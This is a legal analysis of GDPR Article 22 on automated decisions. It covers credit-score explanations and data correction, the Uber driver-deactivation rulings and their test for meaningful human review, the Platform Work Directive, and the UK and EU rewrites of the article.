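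In a real case, the agency may not know the operator's threshold, so it can explain the score but only the operator can explain why 62 was too low. If the model has hundreds of inputs, many different changes would also reverse the result, and the company chooses which ones to mention. It could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address longer, and leave out the bill. She can't change how long she has lived there, but the bill may be a mistake that she could have corrected. Requiring the company to give the weight of each factor, as Richard de la Tour proposed, would make it harder to leave out factors like the bill.

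### When the company pleads a trade secret

Austrian law denied people access to their data "as a rule" if an answer would endanger a company's trade secret, and Austria's Supreme Court treated scoring algorithms as trade secrets. In practice, a credit agency could refuse almost any detailed request. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

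The outcome can be partial disclosure. In the example, the agency might persuade a judge to keep its full points table confidential because a competitor could copy it, but it would struggle to justify withholding the 20 points the applicant lost over one bill. Richard de la Tour expected real conflicts to be uncommon because people rarely need the algorithm, which companies most want to protect.

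The Vienna judges had recognised that if only a judge sees the material, the person affected cannot check it herself and may be unable to argue about it. Despite this drawback, an independent check is much better than relying on the company's word, as CK had to. A bigger practical obstacle is that somebody must first bring the dispute before an authority or court. The Austrian authority did try to reach companies directly. Twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the right to an explanation of credit scores.

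The right to an explanation also requires a concrete decision about the person. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score, and two years later the customer asked the credit agency for information about it. A lower court ordered the agency to explain its logic, since a poor score could lead the seller to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that order because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about this customer, and the mere possibility of one was not enough.

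CK met this condition easily because the operator told her why it was refusing her. A shopper who does not see "pay by invoice" at the checkout may never learn that software made a decision, and would then struggle to show that there was a decision to explain.

### What a person can have corrected

The applicant may find a mistake in the explanation. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. Deciding what "inaccurate" means is difficult when the data include somebody's assessment of her.

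The leading case is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), which interpreted the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 2009, Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam for the fourth time. The examining body rejected his challenge to the result, so he asked for his personal data and received 17 documents, but not his exam script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts.

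He still had no right to correct his wrong answers. According to the court, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an exam script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day, which wrong answers do accurately. He would have had a right to correction if the examining body had mixed up his script with another candidate's, lost part of it, or recorded comments that did not match what the examiner thought.

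If the €85 bill belongs to someone else with the same name, the agency has made the same kind of mistake as an exam board that mixes up two scripts, and the applicant can have the entry corrected. The agency may demand only reasonable proof. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), describes a dispute over the gender that Hungary's asylum register recorded for a transgender person. The authorities wanted proof of gender reassignment surgery before changing the entry. The CJEU held that they could ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that the person could reasonably be expected to provide, but could never require surgery. Accuracy again depended on the purpose of the data. If the register existed to identify people, the CJEU reasoned, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which the person lived.

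By that standard, a credit agency could reasonably ask the applicant for a letter from the electricity company or proof of her date of birth, but could hardly tell her to sue the company first. But the ruling in the Hungarian case was based partly on bodily integrity, so courts may well tolerate more demanding requests when only a credit file is at stake.

An inferred score can be wrong because the agency failed to follow its own method. If it added up the applicant's points as 52 when they come to 62, the recorded score is like an examiner's comment that somebody copied incorrectly. She can have it corrected, and the breakdown of her points is enough to prove the error.

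Guesses about facts are harder to correct. Suppose the agency estimates from her district that she earns €1,400 a month, when she really earns €2,600. If the file gives €1,400 as her income, a payslip proves it wrong. If the file gives it as the typical income in her district, the figure may be accurate, and she can probably only add her real income in a supplementary statement. Forecasts are harder still. A score that puts her in a group with many late payers is not inaccurate merely because she would have paid on time, just as the patient in the regulators' example could belong to a high-risk group without ever falling ill. All this rests on analogy, because *Nowak* concerned an examiner and not a credit agency, but the purpose test transfers quite naturally.

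*A disputed judgement.* The applicant may accept every entry and every sum but still think it absurd that moving house should count against her for a €10 contract. Evidence about her data won't help, because nothing in her file is inaccurate. She has to contest the decision, because she is disputing the rule itself or its use in her case.

### Why a correction does not reopen the decision

Article 16 applies to the data an organisation holds, so the agency complies by deleting the €85 bill, but the operator's refusal still stands. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the agency to report the correction to the companies that received the wrong data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The operator will then know that it relied on a mistake, but neither article requires it to decide again.

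Keeping the two apart makes some sense, because a correction often doesn't change the decision. If the agency had recorded eight months at the applicant's address when she had lived there for two years, the correction would raise her score to 67, and the operator would still refuse her. But someone has to apply the decision rule to the new data to find that out, and Article 16 does not require anyone to do so.

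The applicant therefore has to contest the decision as well as correct the data. She can't know what to correct until she has the explanation, and a challenge based on the old score will probably fail. If each request takes the normal month to answer, the explanation, correction and challenge will take three months in total. It may be faster to send the operator the evidence about the bill and ask it to reconsider, without waiting for the agency to update its file.

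### What it means to contest a decision

The operator's duties once she contests the refusal are less clear. Sarra, a legal philosopher at Padua, argues that the operator must do considerably more than have an employee look at the file. Article 22(3) lists human intervention, the expression of a view and the right to contest separately, so each should mean something different. Contesting also differs from objecting under Article 21, because an objection targets the processing of data, while someone contesting a decision attacks its outcome and has to give arguments.

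Sarra uses Roman law to explain what the right to contest a decision involves. *Litis contestatio* was the stage of a trial at which the parties fixed the terms of their dispute before witnesses, so that a judge could decide it. He concludes from this that an organisation must hear the person, let her bring evidence and give her a decision from someone equally distant from both sides. It must also plan for such disputes when it designs the system, an idea that he and other scholars, including Marco Almada, call "contestability by design".

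An employee who opens the file, sees 62 points against a threshold of 70 and confirms the refusal of the phone contract has intervened, and may even have checked that the software worked properly. But on Sarra's account, the operator has not yet dealt with the challenge. It would have to answer the customer's argument that moving house is a poor guide to whether someone will pay a phone bill, and consider evidence such as years of rent paid on time.

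The main reply, which Sarra attributes to Almada, is that human intervention is simply how an organisation handles a challenge. Article 22(3) gives this reply some support, because it provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller" and does not mention an impartial judge. The reviewer can therefore be an employee of the company that made the decision. A small lender could hardly set up anything like a tribunal for each refused loan.

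Sarra is more convincing about explanation. In 2020 he argued that the right to contest would be nearly worthless without an explanation, and the CJEU adopted much the same reasoning five years later. He went further than the court, though, and wanted the content of the explanation to depend on the dispute, so that a company might even have to justify using an opaque system at all. The CJEU requires only an account of how the system reached its result, and has not endorsed his quasi-judicial procedure.

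There is also a technical objection to treating the two rights separately. Once a competent employee has reviewed the refusal, one could argue that it is no longer solely automated and that the right to contest it has disappeared. Sarra recognises that a company could abuse this by telling a manager to confirm every refusal. He answers that if the reviewer changes the outcome, that is a new human decision and Article 22 no longer applies, but if the reviewer merely confirms it, the decision is still automated and the person can still contest it. This prevents the abuse, but it is hard to reconcile with a case in which the employee studied the file carefully and honestly agreed with the software.

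## Uber's deactivated drivers and what counts as human review

Four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that its employees had examined each case and agreed with the software. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown this for three of the drivers, even though it had named a team, an office and a procedure. The court treated those three closures as solely automated decisions that broke Article 22.

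### From a fraud flag to a closed account

According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling, Uber first used software called ERAF to look for fraud with dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then took over. Under internal protocols, they were to look beyond the software's information for other facts that confirmed or ruled out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the two had to agree before Uber closed an account.

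Uber messaged each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only driver 3 learned what the alleged fraud was, and Uber had also interviewed that driver before deactivating the account.

The closures ended the drivers' contracts with Uber, which is a legal effect, and cut off their income from the app. The judges said the accusations could also endanger the drivers' taxi licences. They quoted an email in which Uber warned that it might notify the police, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the organisation that backed the drivers. The effects were clearly significant, so the case depended on whether software alone had made the decision.

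### Why two courts disagreed

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Uber. It concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention", relying on the specialised team, the protocols and the requirement that two employees agree (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). The judges accepted Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it, according to *The Ola & Uber Judgments* by the legal scholars Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

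On appeal, Uber again said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. This time the judges asked for signs that the team's work had affected the outcome. They concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The court reached this conclusion because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted drivers 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

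The two courts heard much the same account, but the District Court accepted a description of how Uber handled such cases in general, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence about these four. The Court of Appeal's approach is fairer to the drivers, who could not have known what happened in an office in Kraków. Uber would have had notes if an employee there had opened a driver's trip records, considered an innocent explanation and written down why it failed.

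For driver 3, the judges found actual human intervention sufficiently plausible because Uber's statement that the interview had taken place was undisputed. An interview is only indirect evidence, though, since an employee can listen to a driver and then close the account because the software requires it. According to BDK Advokati's account, the court did not ask whether the interviewer could have decided otherwise.

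Driver 3 also lost the claim to an explanation, because the court read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as giving that right only for decisions that fall under Article 22. It ordered Uber to tell the other three drivers the factors behind the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", and rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court's narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

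His criticism is persuasive. Drivers need to understand their fraud scores just as much when an employee interviews them as when nobody does. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to involve a human just enough to avoid having to explain the software.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling entitling the drivers to their information. It imposed a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

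### Review before the decision and review after it

Article 22 does not apply to the closure of a driver's account if a person had a real part in the decision beforehand. The human intervention that Article 22(3) requires comes later, after software has made a decision that an exception allows.

Companies sometimes answer complaints about human review of the original decision by pointing to human review on appeal. Uber now promises drivers who lose access that a real person evaluates every appeal. This helps drivers and may well satisfy part of Article 22(3), but the original closure was still automated. If no exception applied, it was unlawful before the driver appealed.

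The timing of human review was central to the fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should "first" have reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

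The fine concerns a different kind of decision from the one the Amsterdam court examined. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. Uber disputes part of this. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

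Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, that would not settle the question of temporary ones. If software blocks a driver on Monday morning and an employee clears her on Thursday evening, she has lost four days' income because of a decision no human took, however well the employee reviewed her case. The authority treats the block itself as a decision.

A platform can reasonably reply that some blocks cannot wait, for instance when a stranger seems to be using a driver's account to pick up passengers. The contract exception might cover a short block in such a case. A block for low ratings would be harder to justify, because ratings build up over weeks and an employee has time to review them. The EU's planned reform would help Uber argue necessity, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

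The speed of a later review matters for the same reason. In a policy for Colorado, where the GDPR does not apply, Uber (2026) says that drivers should be able to request a review of decisions that remove their access for more than seven days, except in the most serious cases. A driver who lives on weekly earnings could lose nearly a week's pay without reaching that threshold.

### A test for meaningful review

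The EU regulators' guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Turki reports that in the Amsterdam case Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority. The court also gave weight to whether anyone had heard the driver. Neither the guidelines nor the court set a minimum time, but a reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. In practice, then, a human review can be tested by whether the reviewer had enough authority, information, competence and time, and whether the driver was heard.

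In a hypothetical case, a driver's last six trips each took much longer than the app predicted because the city had closed a bridge. The software flags the trips as possible detours to raise the fare, and two reviewers receive her case.

| | Rubber-stamp reviewer | Real reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can confirm the closure alone, but needs a manager's approval to clear the driver | Can clear the driver and lift the block |
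| Information | Sees a fraud score and the names of the rules that she triggered | Also sees her routes, other drivers' routes and messages from passengers |
| Competence | Follows a script and does not know what causes false alarms | Knows how the rules work and which innocent behaviour triggers them |
| Time | Has 320 cases in an eight-hour shift, or 90 seconds for each | Can keep the case open until the facts are clear |
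| Hearing | Sends the driver a notice after closing the account | Tells her the accusation and waits for her answer before deciding |

The first reviewer confirms the deactivation because nothing on his screen mentions a bridge, and clearing the driver would take longer than the 90 seconds he has. The second reviewer sees that every driver in the area made the same detour, and the driver sends her a photograph of the sign saying the bridge is closed. Uber would probably have won its case if it had kept notes of a review like the second one.

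Most real reviewers will fall somewhere between these two. Authority and information seem indispensable, since a reviewer who cannot change the result, or who sees only the software's conclusion, adds nothing to it. The need for a hearing is more debatable. Article 22(3) guarantees people a chance to put their point of view, but a decision made without a hearing is not necessarily solely automated. A bank employee who reads a whole loan application and refuses it without calling the applicant has surely made the decision herself.

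The Amsterdam judges seem to have treated the missing conversation with the driver as evidence that little investigation took place. An accusation of fraud usually depends on what the driver knew and intended. Trip data rarely show this, so an investigator who never asks the driver probably hasn't investigated much. In the bridge example, though, the route data alone could have cleared the driver. A company with good records of such checks might persuade a court without an interview.

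Uber's rule that two employees must agree adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false alarm in five. If they work independently, both will wrongly confirm only one in 25. But if both look at the same score and trust it for the same reason, the second will repeat the first one's mistake, and both will wrongly confirm close to one in five.

A regulator could test human review by checking whether reviewers clear drivers the software wrongly flagged. It could re-examine a sample of closed accounts or slip known false alarms into the review queue. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is not enough, because a low rate may only mean that the software is usually right. If it flags 1,000 drivers and 950 have committed fraud, a perfect reviewer would still confirm 95% of the flags, while a reviewer who confirms them all would let 50 innocent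 drivers lose their work.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU now has a more specific law for drivers and couriers, the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), which sets rules for companies that organise people's work through apps or websites. Its rules on automated systems cover self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because many platforms treat their drivers as self-employed.

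The directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike under Article 22, a platform can't automate these decisions by arguing that the contract makes automation necessary or that the driver consented. Software may still flag the driver with the six slow trips, but a person has to decide whether to block her.

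The platform must also give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and it has the same duty when it refuses to pay for work. Uber accused drivers 1, 2 and 4 of fraud without telling them what they had allegedly done, and those messages would hardly meet this duty. Workers can also ask for an explanation, and the platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons.

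If the driver asks for a review of the decision, the platform has two weeks, rather than the GDPR's usual month, to send her a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it quickly or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

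These rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that software makes or merely supports, so driver 3 would have had them despite the interview. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, saw this as a strength of the European Commission's original proposal, because it removes the benefit to companies of adding a token human. Showing that an employee took part can help a company a great deal under Article 22, but much less under the directive.

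The directive is less specific about how well the human has to decide. A platform could have an employee click "confirm" 320 times a day and argue that a human took each decision. Courts will probably need something like the Amsterdam test to reject that argument. But the directive makes rubber-stamping riskier. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the power to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Requiring written reasons also helps, because an employee who has to explain why six slow trips amount to fraud may notice the closed bridge. It doesn't help if software writes the reasons and the employee only sends them.

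Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers in a country that missed the deadline do not automatically gain these rights against a platform, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. They still depend mainly on Article 22 and any protection national law already offered.

### When review becomes a formality

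Many people who doubt the value of human review accept the whole test but argue that companies will not meet it at scale. Platforms use software because they have too many drivers for managers to know. Careful review takes an hour of skilled work, while a click takes almost no time and leaves a record that looks much the same. An employee who clears a driver may have to answer for it if the driver turns out to be a fraudster, but rarely hears about an innocent driver who gave up. On this view, a legal duty to involve humans mostly creates people to blame for the software's mistakes.

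Some evidence from European cases supports this. In the SCHUFA case, banks formally made the final decision but almost always followed a low score. Uber had specialists, protocols and a unanimity rule but could not show what its reviewers had contributed. Neither case shows how many wrong results reviewers miss. A bank may follow a score because the score is good, and Uber's missing records do not prove that nobody reviewed the results.

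Platforms also differ in whether workers can reach a human after a decision. Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, examined seven companies in Poland. It found no evidence that workers for Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt had access to human support within a reasonable time, but Babysits, Glovo and Pyszne.pl showed that they had an effective process for appealing against low ratings, payment problems and deactivations.

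Glovo's result is a reason not to be too pessimistic. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority took action against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, over an algorithm that cut off work for riders with low ratings. Clifford and colleagues report that the authority objected, among other things, to the lack of any human review or way to challenge the decision. Glovo's result comes from Poland rather than Italy, and a process that is effective on paper may still disappoint a rider, but large delivery platforms evidently can build one.

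The objection is also weaker when a decision is rare and serious. A platform that closes 2,000 accounts a year and spends two hours reviewing each one needs 4,000 hours of work, or two to three full-time employees, which a large company can afford. A platform with 200,000 flags a year would need more than 200 people, and it has a good reason to make the software more accurate before asking anyone to review the results.

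Pay and ride allocation are much harder to fit into this system, because software decides them every time a passenger requests a car. The foundation WIE International has brought a class action in the Netherlands, arguing that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and assigning rides without human intervention. In one of the linked 2023 cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found that the pricing system as a whole affects drivers considerably, since each fare helps determine what they earn. No employee could review every fare before the passenger gets into the car. If the foundation wins, Uber will need either an exception that covers automated pay or a system in which people set the fare rules and software does much less.

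## Two rewrites of Article 22, in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Companies that cannot involve an employee in every decision need either an exception to Article 22 or a change to the article itself. In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version with rules that allow most solely automated decisions. The EU is still negotiating a narrower change, which would make it easier for a company to rely on its contract with the person affected to justify a solely automated decision.

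### Britain's new default

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. British statute now contains roughly the test that Uber failed in Amsterdam, although the Act doesn't specify how much authority, information or time a reviewer needs.

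The Act drops the general restriction on such decisions. A lender used to need one of the three exceptions, but now needs only one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, which include its own legitimate interests. Suppose a British lender used software to refuse loans in 2025 without meeting any of the exceptions. Those refusals were unlawful if the old article was a ban, as the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case for the EU's version. British courts may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. In 2027 the same lender can lawfully refuse loans this way if it offers the safeguards the Act requires.

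Two restrictions remain, both in Article 22B. The first is that an organisation may not leave a significant decision to software alone if it is based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless one of two exceptions applies. One is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing. The other is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and in either case the processing serves a substantial public interest. An insurer that wants to use software to turn people down because of their medical history is therefore in much the same position as before.

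The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground that the 2025 Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. An organisation that uses this ground does not have to weigh its interest against the person's, but it may not leave a significant decision to software. A bank could rely on this ground to process payment data to detect fraud, but not to let software close a customer's account.

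### The safeguards, and how easy a challenge has to be

Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant decision that software takes alone. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The last three closely match Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR. In the UK, the safeguards now apply whatever the legal ground for the decision, including when a statute authorises it.

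The duty to give information could help people more than its wording suggests, because a refused applicant cannot contest an automated decision if she thinks a bank employee made it. But the Act sets no deadline for telling her and does not prescribe what the notice must contain. The older section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 was more exact about decisions authorised by law. The organisation had to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and the person then had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated.

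The 2025 Act is more concrete about complaints. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to make it easy for people to complain about breaches of data protection law, for instance by providing a form that people can fill in electronically or by other means. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, respond without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. An applicant can use this procedure if the lender never offered her human intervention. It is less useful if she received every safeguard but thinks the lender judged her wrongly, because she is not alleging a breach. She then has to contest the decision under Article 22C, which does not mention a form.

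Under Article 22D, ministers may make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. They may also add to the safeguards, but may not use this power to amend Article 22C. The power over human involvement deserves the most attention. A regulation could provide that review by someone with 90 seconds for each case does not count as meaningful involvement, but another government could declare that it does, and the safeguards would then no longer apply to those decisions.

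The argument for the British reform is that people keep their remedies while companies gain certainty. A company no longer has to work out whether its contract makes automation necessary, and if software decides more accurately or quickly than staff, customers may benefit too. The objection is that the reform shifts the effort from the company to the person affected. A ban protects people who have never heard of it, but under Article 22C an applicant gets a human decision only if she learns what happened and asks for a review.

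The reform does widen the older right to object under Article 21. A person can use that right when an organisation relies on legitimate interests, and more organisations can now automate decisions on that ground. An employer that relies on it to screen job applications automatically may therefore face objections that it would not have faced under the contract exception. A lender can usually avoid such objections by relying on the contract that the applicant has asked for.

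### The Commission's version

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed its change on 19 November 2025. It is a small part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also revises the rules on cookies, data sharing and security incidents. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, must agree on a text before it can become law. Three wordings are now under consideration. The third comes from the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May.

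| Version | Opening rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | A "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, followed by exceptions | The decision must be necessary for the contract; the article is silent on whether a human could have taken it |
| Commission, November 2025 | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in three cases | It makes no difference whether a human could have taken the decision |
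| Council draft, May 2026 | Restores the "right not to be subject to" such a decision, "unless such processing" meets one of three conditions | The preamble explains that the possibility of a human decision does not rule out automation |

The Commission's opening words are arguably a clearer prohibition than the ones they would replace, although they turn a right into what looks like a permission. They allow the decisions Article 22 covers in only three cases, which bans them in every other case. This wording would have ended the argument that people must invoke Article 22 before it protects them.

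Removing the word "right" would still have given people an extra argument to win when challenging automated decisions in court. Article 79 of the GDPR gives people access to a court when they consider that an organisation has infringed their rights under the regulation. Today a loan applicant can point to a right in Article 22(1). Under the Commission's wording, a lender might reply that the paragraph only regulates companies and gives her no right to enforce. She would have good answers, because the article would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and Article 82 allows claims for damage caused by any infringement.

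All three versions keep the three safeguards and the special rule for sensitive data, so the most important change is to the contract exception.

### When a machine is "necessary" for a contract

The EU's regulators hold that the contract exception requires the automation itself to be necessary, while Thomas Helbing holds that only the decision has to be necessary.

If an employee needs 20 minutes to assess a loan application, a lender with 300 applications a month needs 100 hours of work, which is less than one full-time job. A lender with 60,000 applications a month needs 20,000 hours, or about 125 full-time employees. Both lenders can automate under Helbing's test, but under the regulators' test the small lender probably has to use people, while the large one may be able to justify software.

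The Commission took Helbing's position. Its version of the exception applies "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", and under its recital 38 a lender with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. A lender might therefore have to choose a model that uses income and repayment history over one that also uses a year of bank transactions, but it would never have to compare either model with a decision by an employee.

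There is a decent argument for this. A human could take almost any decision if a company hired enough staff, so if the test were whether a human decision is possible, the exception would cover almost nothing. Companies also need to know in advance whether the exception applies to them, and the regulators' test depends on volumes and costs that change from year to year, so a small lender would be allowed to automate only after it had grown.

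However, the argument is too weak to justify the Commission's change. The regulators accept automation where the number of decisions makes human review impractical, even if a human could decide each case in principle. If that test is too vague, lawmakers could specify how much delay or cost justifies using software. The Commission instead removed the human alternative from the test, which makes it hard to think of an ordinary consumer contract that the exception would not cover.

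The rest of the GDPR limits the effect somewhat. A lender still needs a general legal ground for using the data, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the CJEU held that the contract ground covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. The Omnibus would not change that ground. A lender could therefore satisfy the new Article 22 and still have to show why it needed a particular piece of data, although it could also try to rely on its legitimate interests.

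### The Council puts the right back

Governments began to undo the Commission's changes early in 2026. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, had opposed the rewrite. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making". Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the first Council compromise, which appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22.

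The EU's data protection authorities had given their joint opinion on the package in February. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they resisted a narrower definition of personal data because of how it would affect data stripped of names. Cyprus, which then held the Council's Presidency, took the opinion into account when preparing a second draft in April.

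In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on that draft, the Presidency of the Council of the EU wrote that it had preserved both "the structure of the prohibition" and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22. This is close to the CJEU's view that the article is a ban even though it uses the word "right". Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that recital 38 now referred to a right not to be subject to automated processing. Restoring the old wording lets courts keep using the rulings that interpret it.

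EDRi's relief was slightly premature, because the Presidency kept the Commission's view of necessity. The April note places it in recital 38, which explains that a lender does not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. The May draft repeats this explanation and keeps the advice to choose the less intrusive automated method.

The point has less force in a recital, because recitals are not binding. This matters because of the new opening rule. The current GDPR requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, while the May draft applies that condition to "such processing", which most naturally means the automated processing. A refused applicant could argue that her contract required a decision but did not require software to take it. The lender would cite recital 38 in reply. A court would probably follow the recital, since the drafters' intention is plain, but the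 literal wording supports the applicant.

The Presidency did not change this compromise for the rest of its term. The Council of the EU's note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no changes to recital 38 or the amendment of Article 22. The draft mandate of 22 June lists late changes on subjects including pseudonymised data, biometric data and data protection officers, but none on automated decisions.

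### Too little simplification, or too much

By June, business groups were more worried than EDRi. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, which technology and medical device associations also signed, describes the EU's data rules as overlapping, fragmented and often contradictory, and argues that they raise costs and hamper innovation. The description is fair for Article 22, since a lender that follows its lawyer's reading of "necessary" may be breaking the law as its regulator reads it, and the two readings have coexisted for years.

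Denmark had a similar concern. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), it said that no single change to the Commission's proposal was unacceptable, but that together the changes left little simplification. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry appeal of 24 June, urged the Council to take more time, and a few days later the Council did. Germany and seven other states had asked for the delay, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a trade association that welcomes the delay.

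Neither side could point to much evidence. Many governments had complained that there was no impact assessment, and the Presidency admitted in June that this had made the proposal harder to examine. Nobody had estimated how many decisions the new contract exception would move from people to software, or how many of those decisions would be worse. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), the Commission holds that the package keeps the same standard of protection. For the contract exception, that is true only if Helbing's reading was already correct.

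### The October mandate and Parliament's timetable

Ireland took over the Presidency in July. The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but approved a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The late bargaining was about trade secrets and the burden on small companies. White's summary of the mandate's GDPR changes does not mention automated decisions either, so the Council probably still wants to restore the right and explain necessity in the preamble.

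Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council made data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position. Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to settle on one in February 2027, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by the heads of government. Agreement may take even longer. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy organisation noyb judged that 248 of those from the centre-right EPP group would weaken privacy. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Parliament could side with the Commission on Article 22, keep the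 present text or write a fourth version. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### Asking for the reasons

The Omnibus would also affect how an applicant prepares a challenge. She gets her explanation through the right of access, and a company may already refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to let companies do the same with access requests from people who use their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

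A bank could argue that an applicant who was refused a loan wants an explanation for another purpose, which is to get the loan. That argument should fail, because the CJEU derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest the decision. But the bank could refuse to explain the decision in an afternoon, while the applicant might need a regulator or a court to overturn that refusal.

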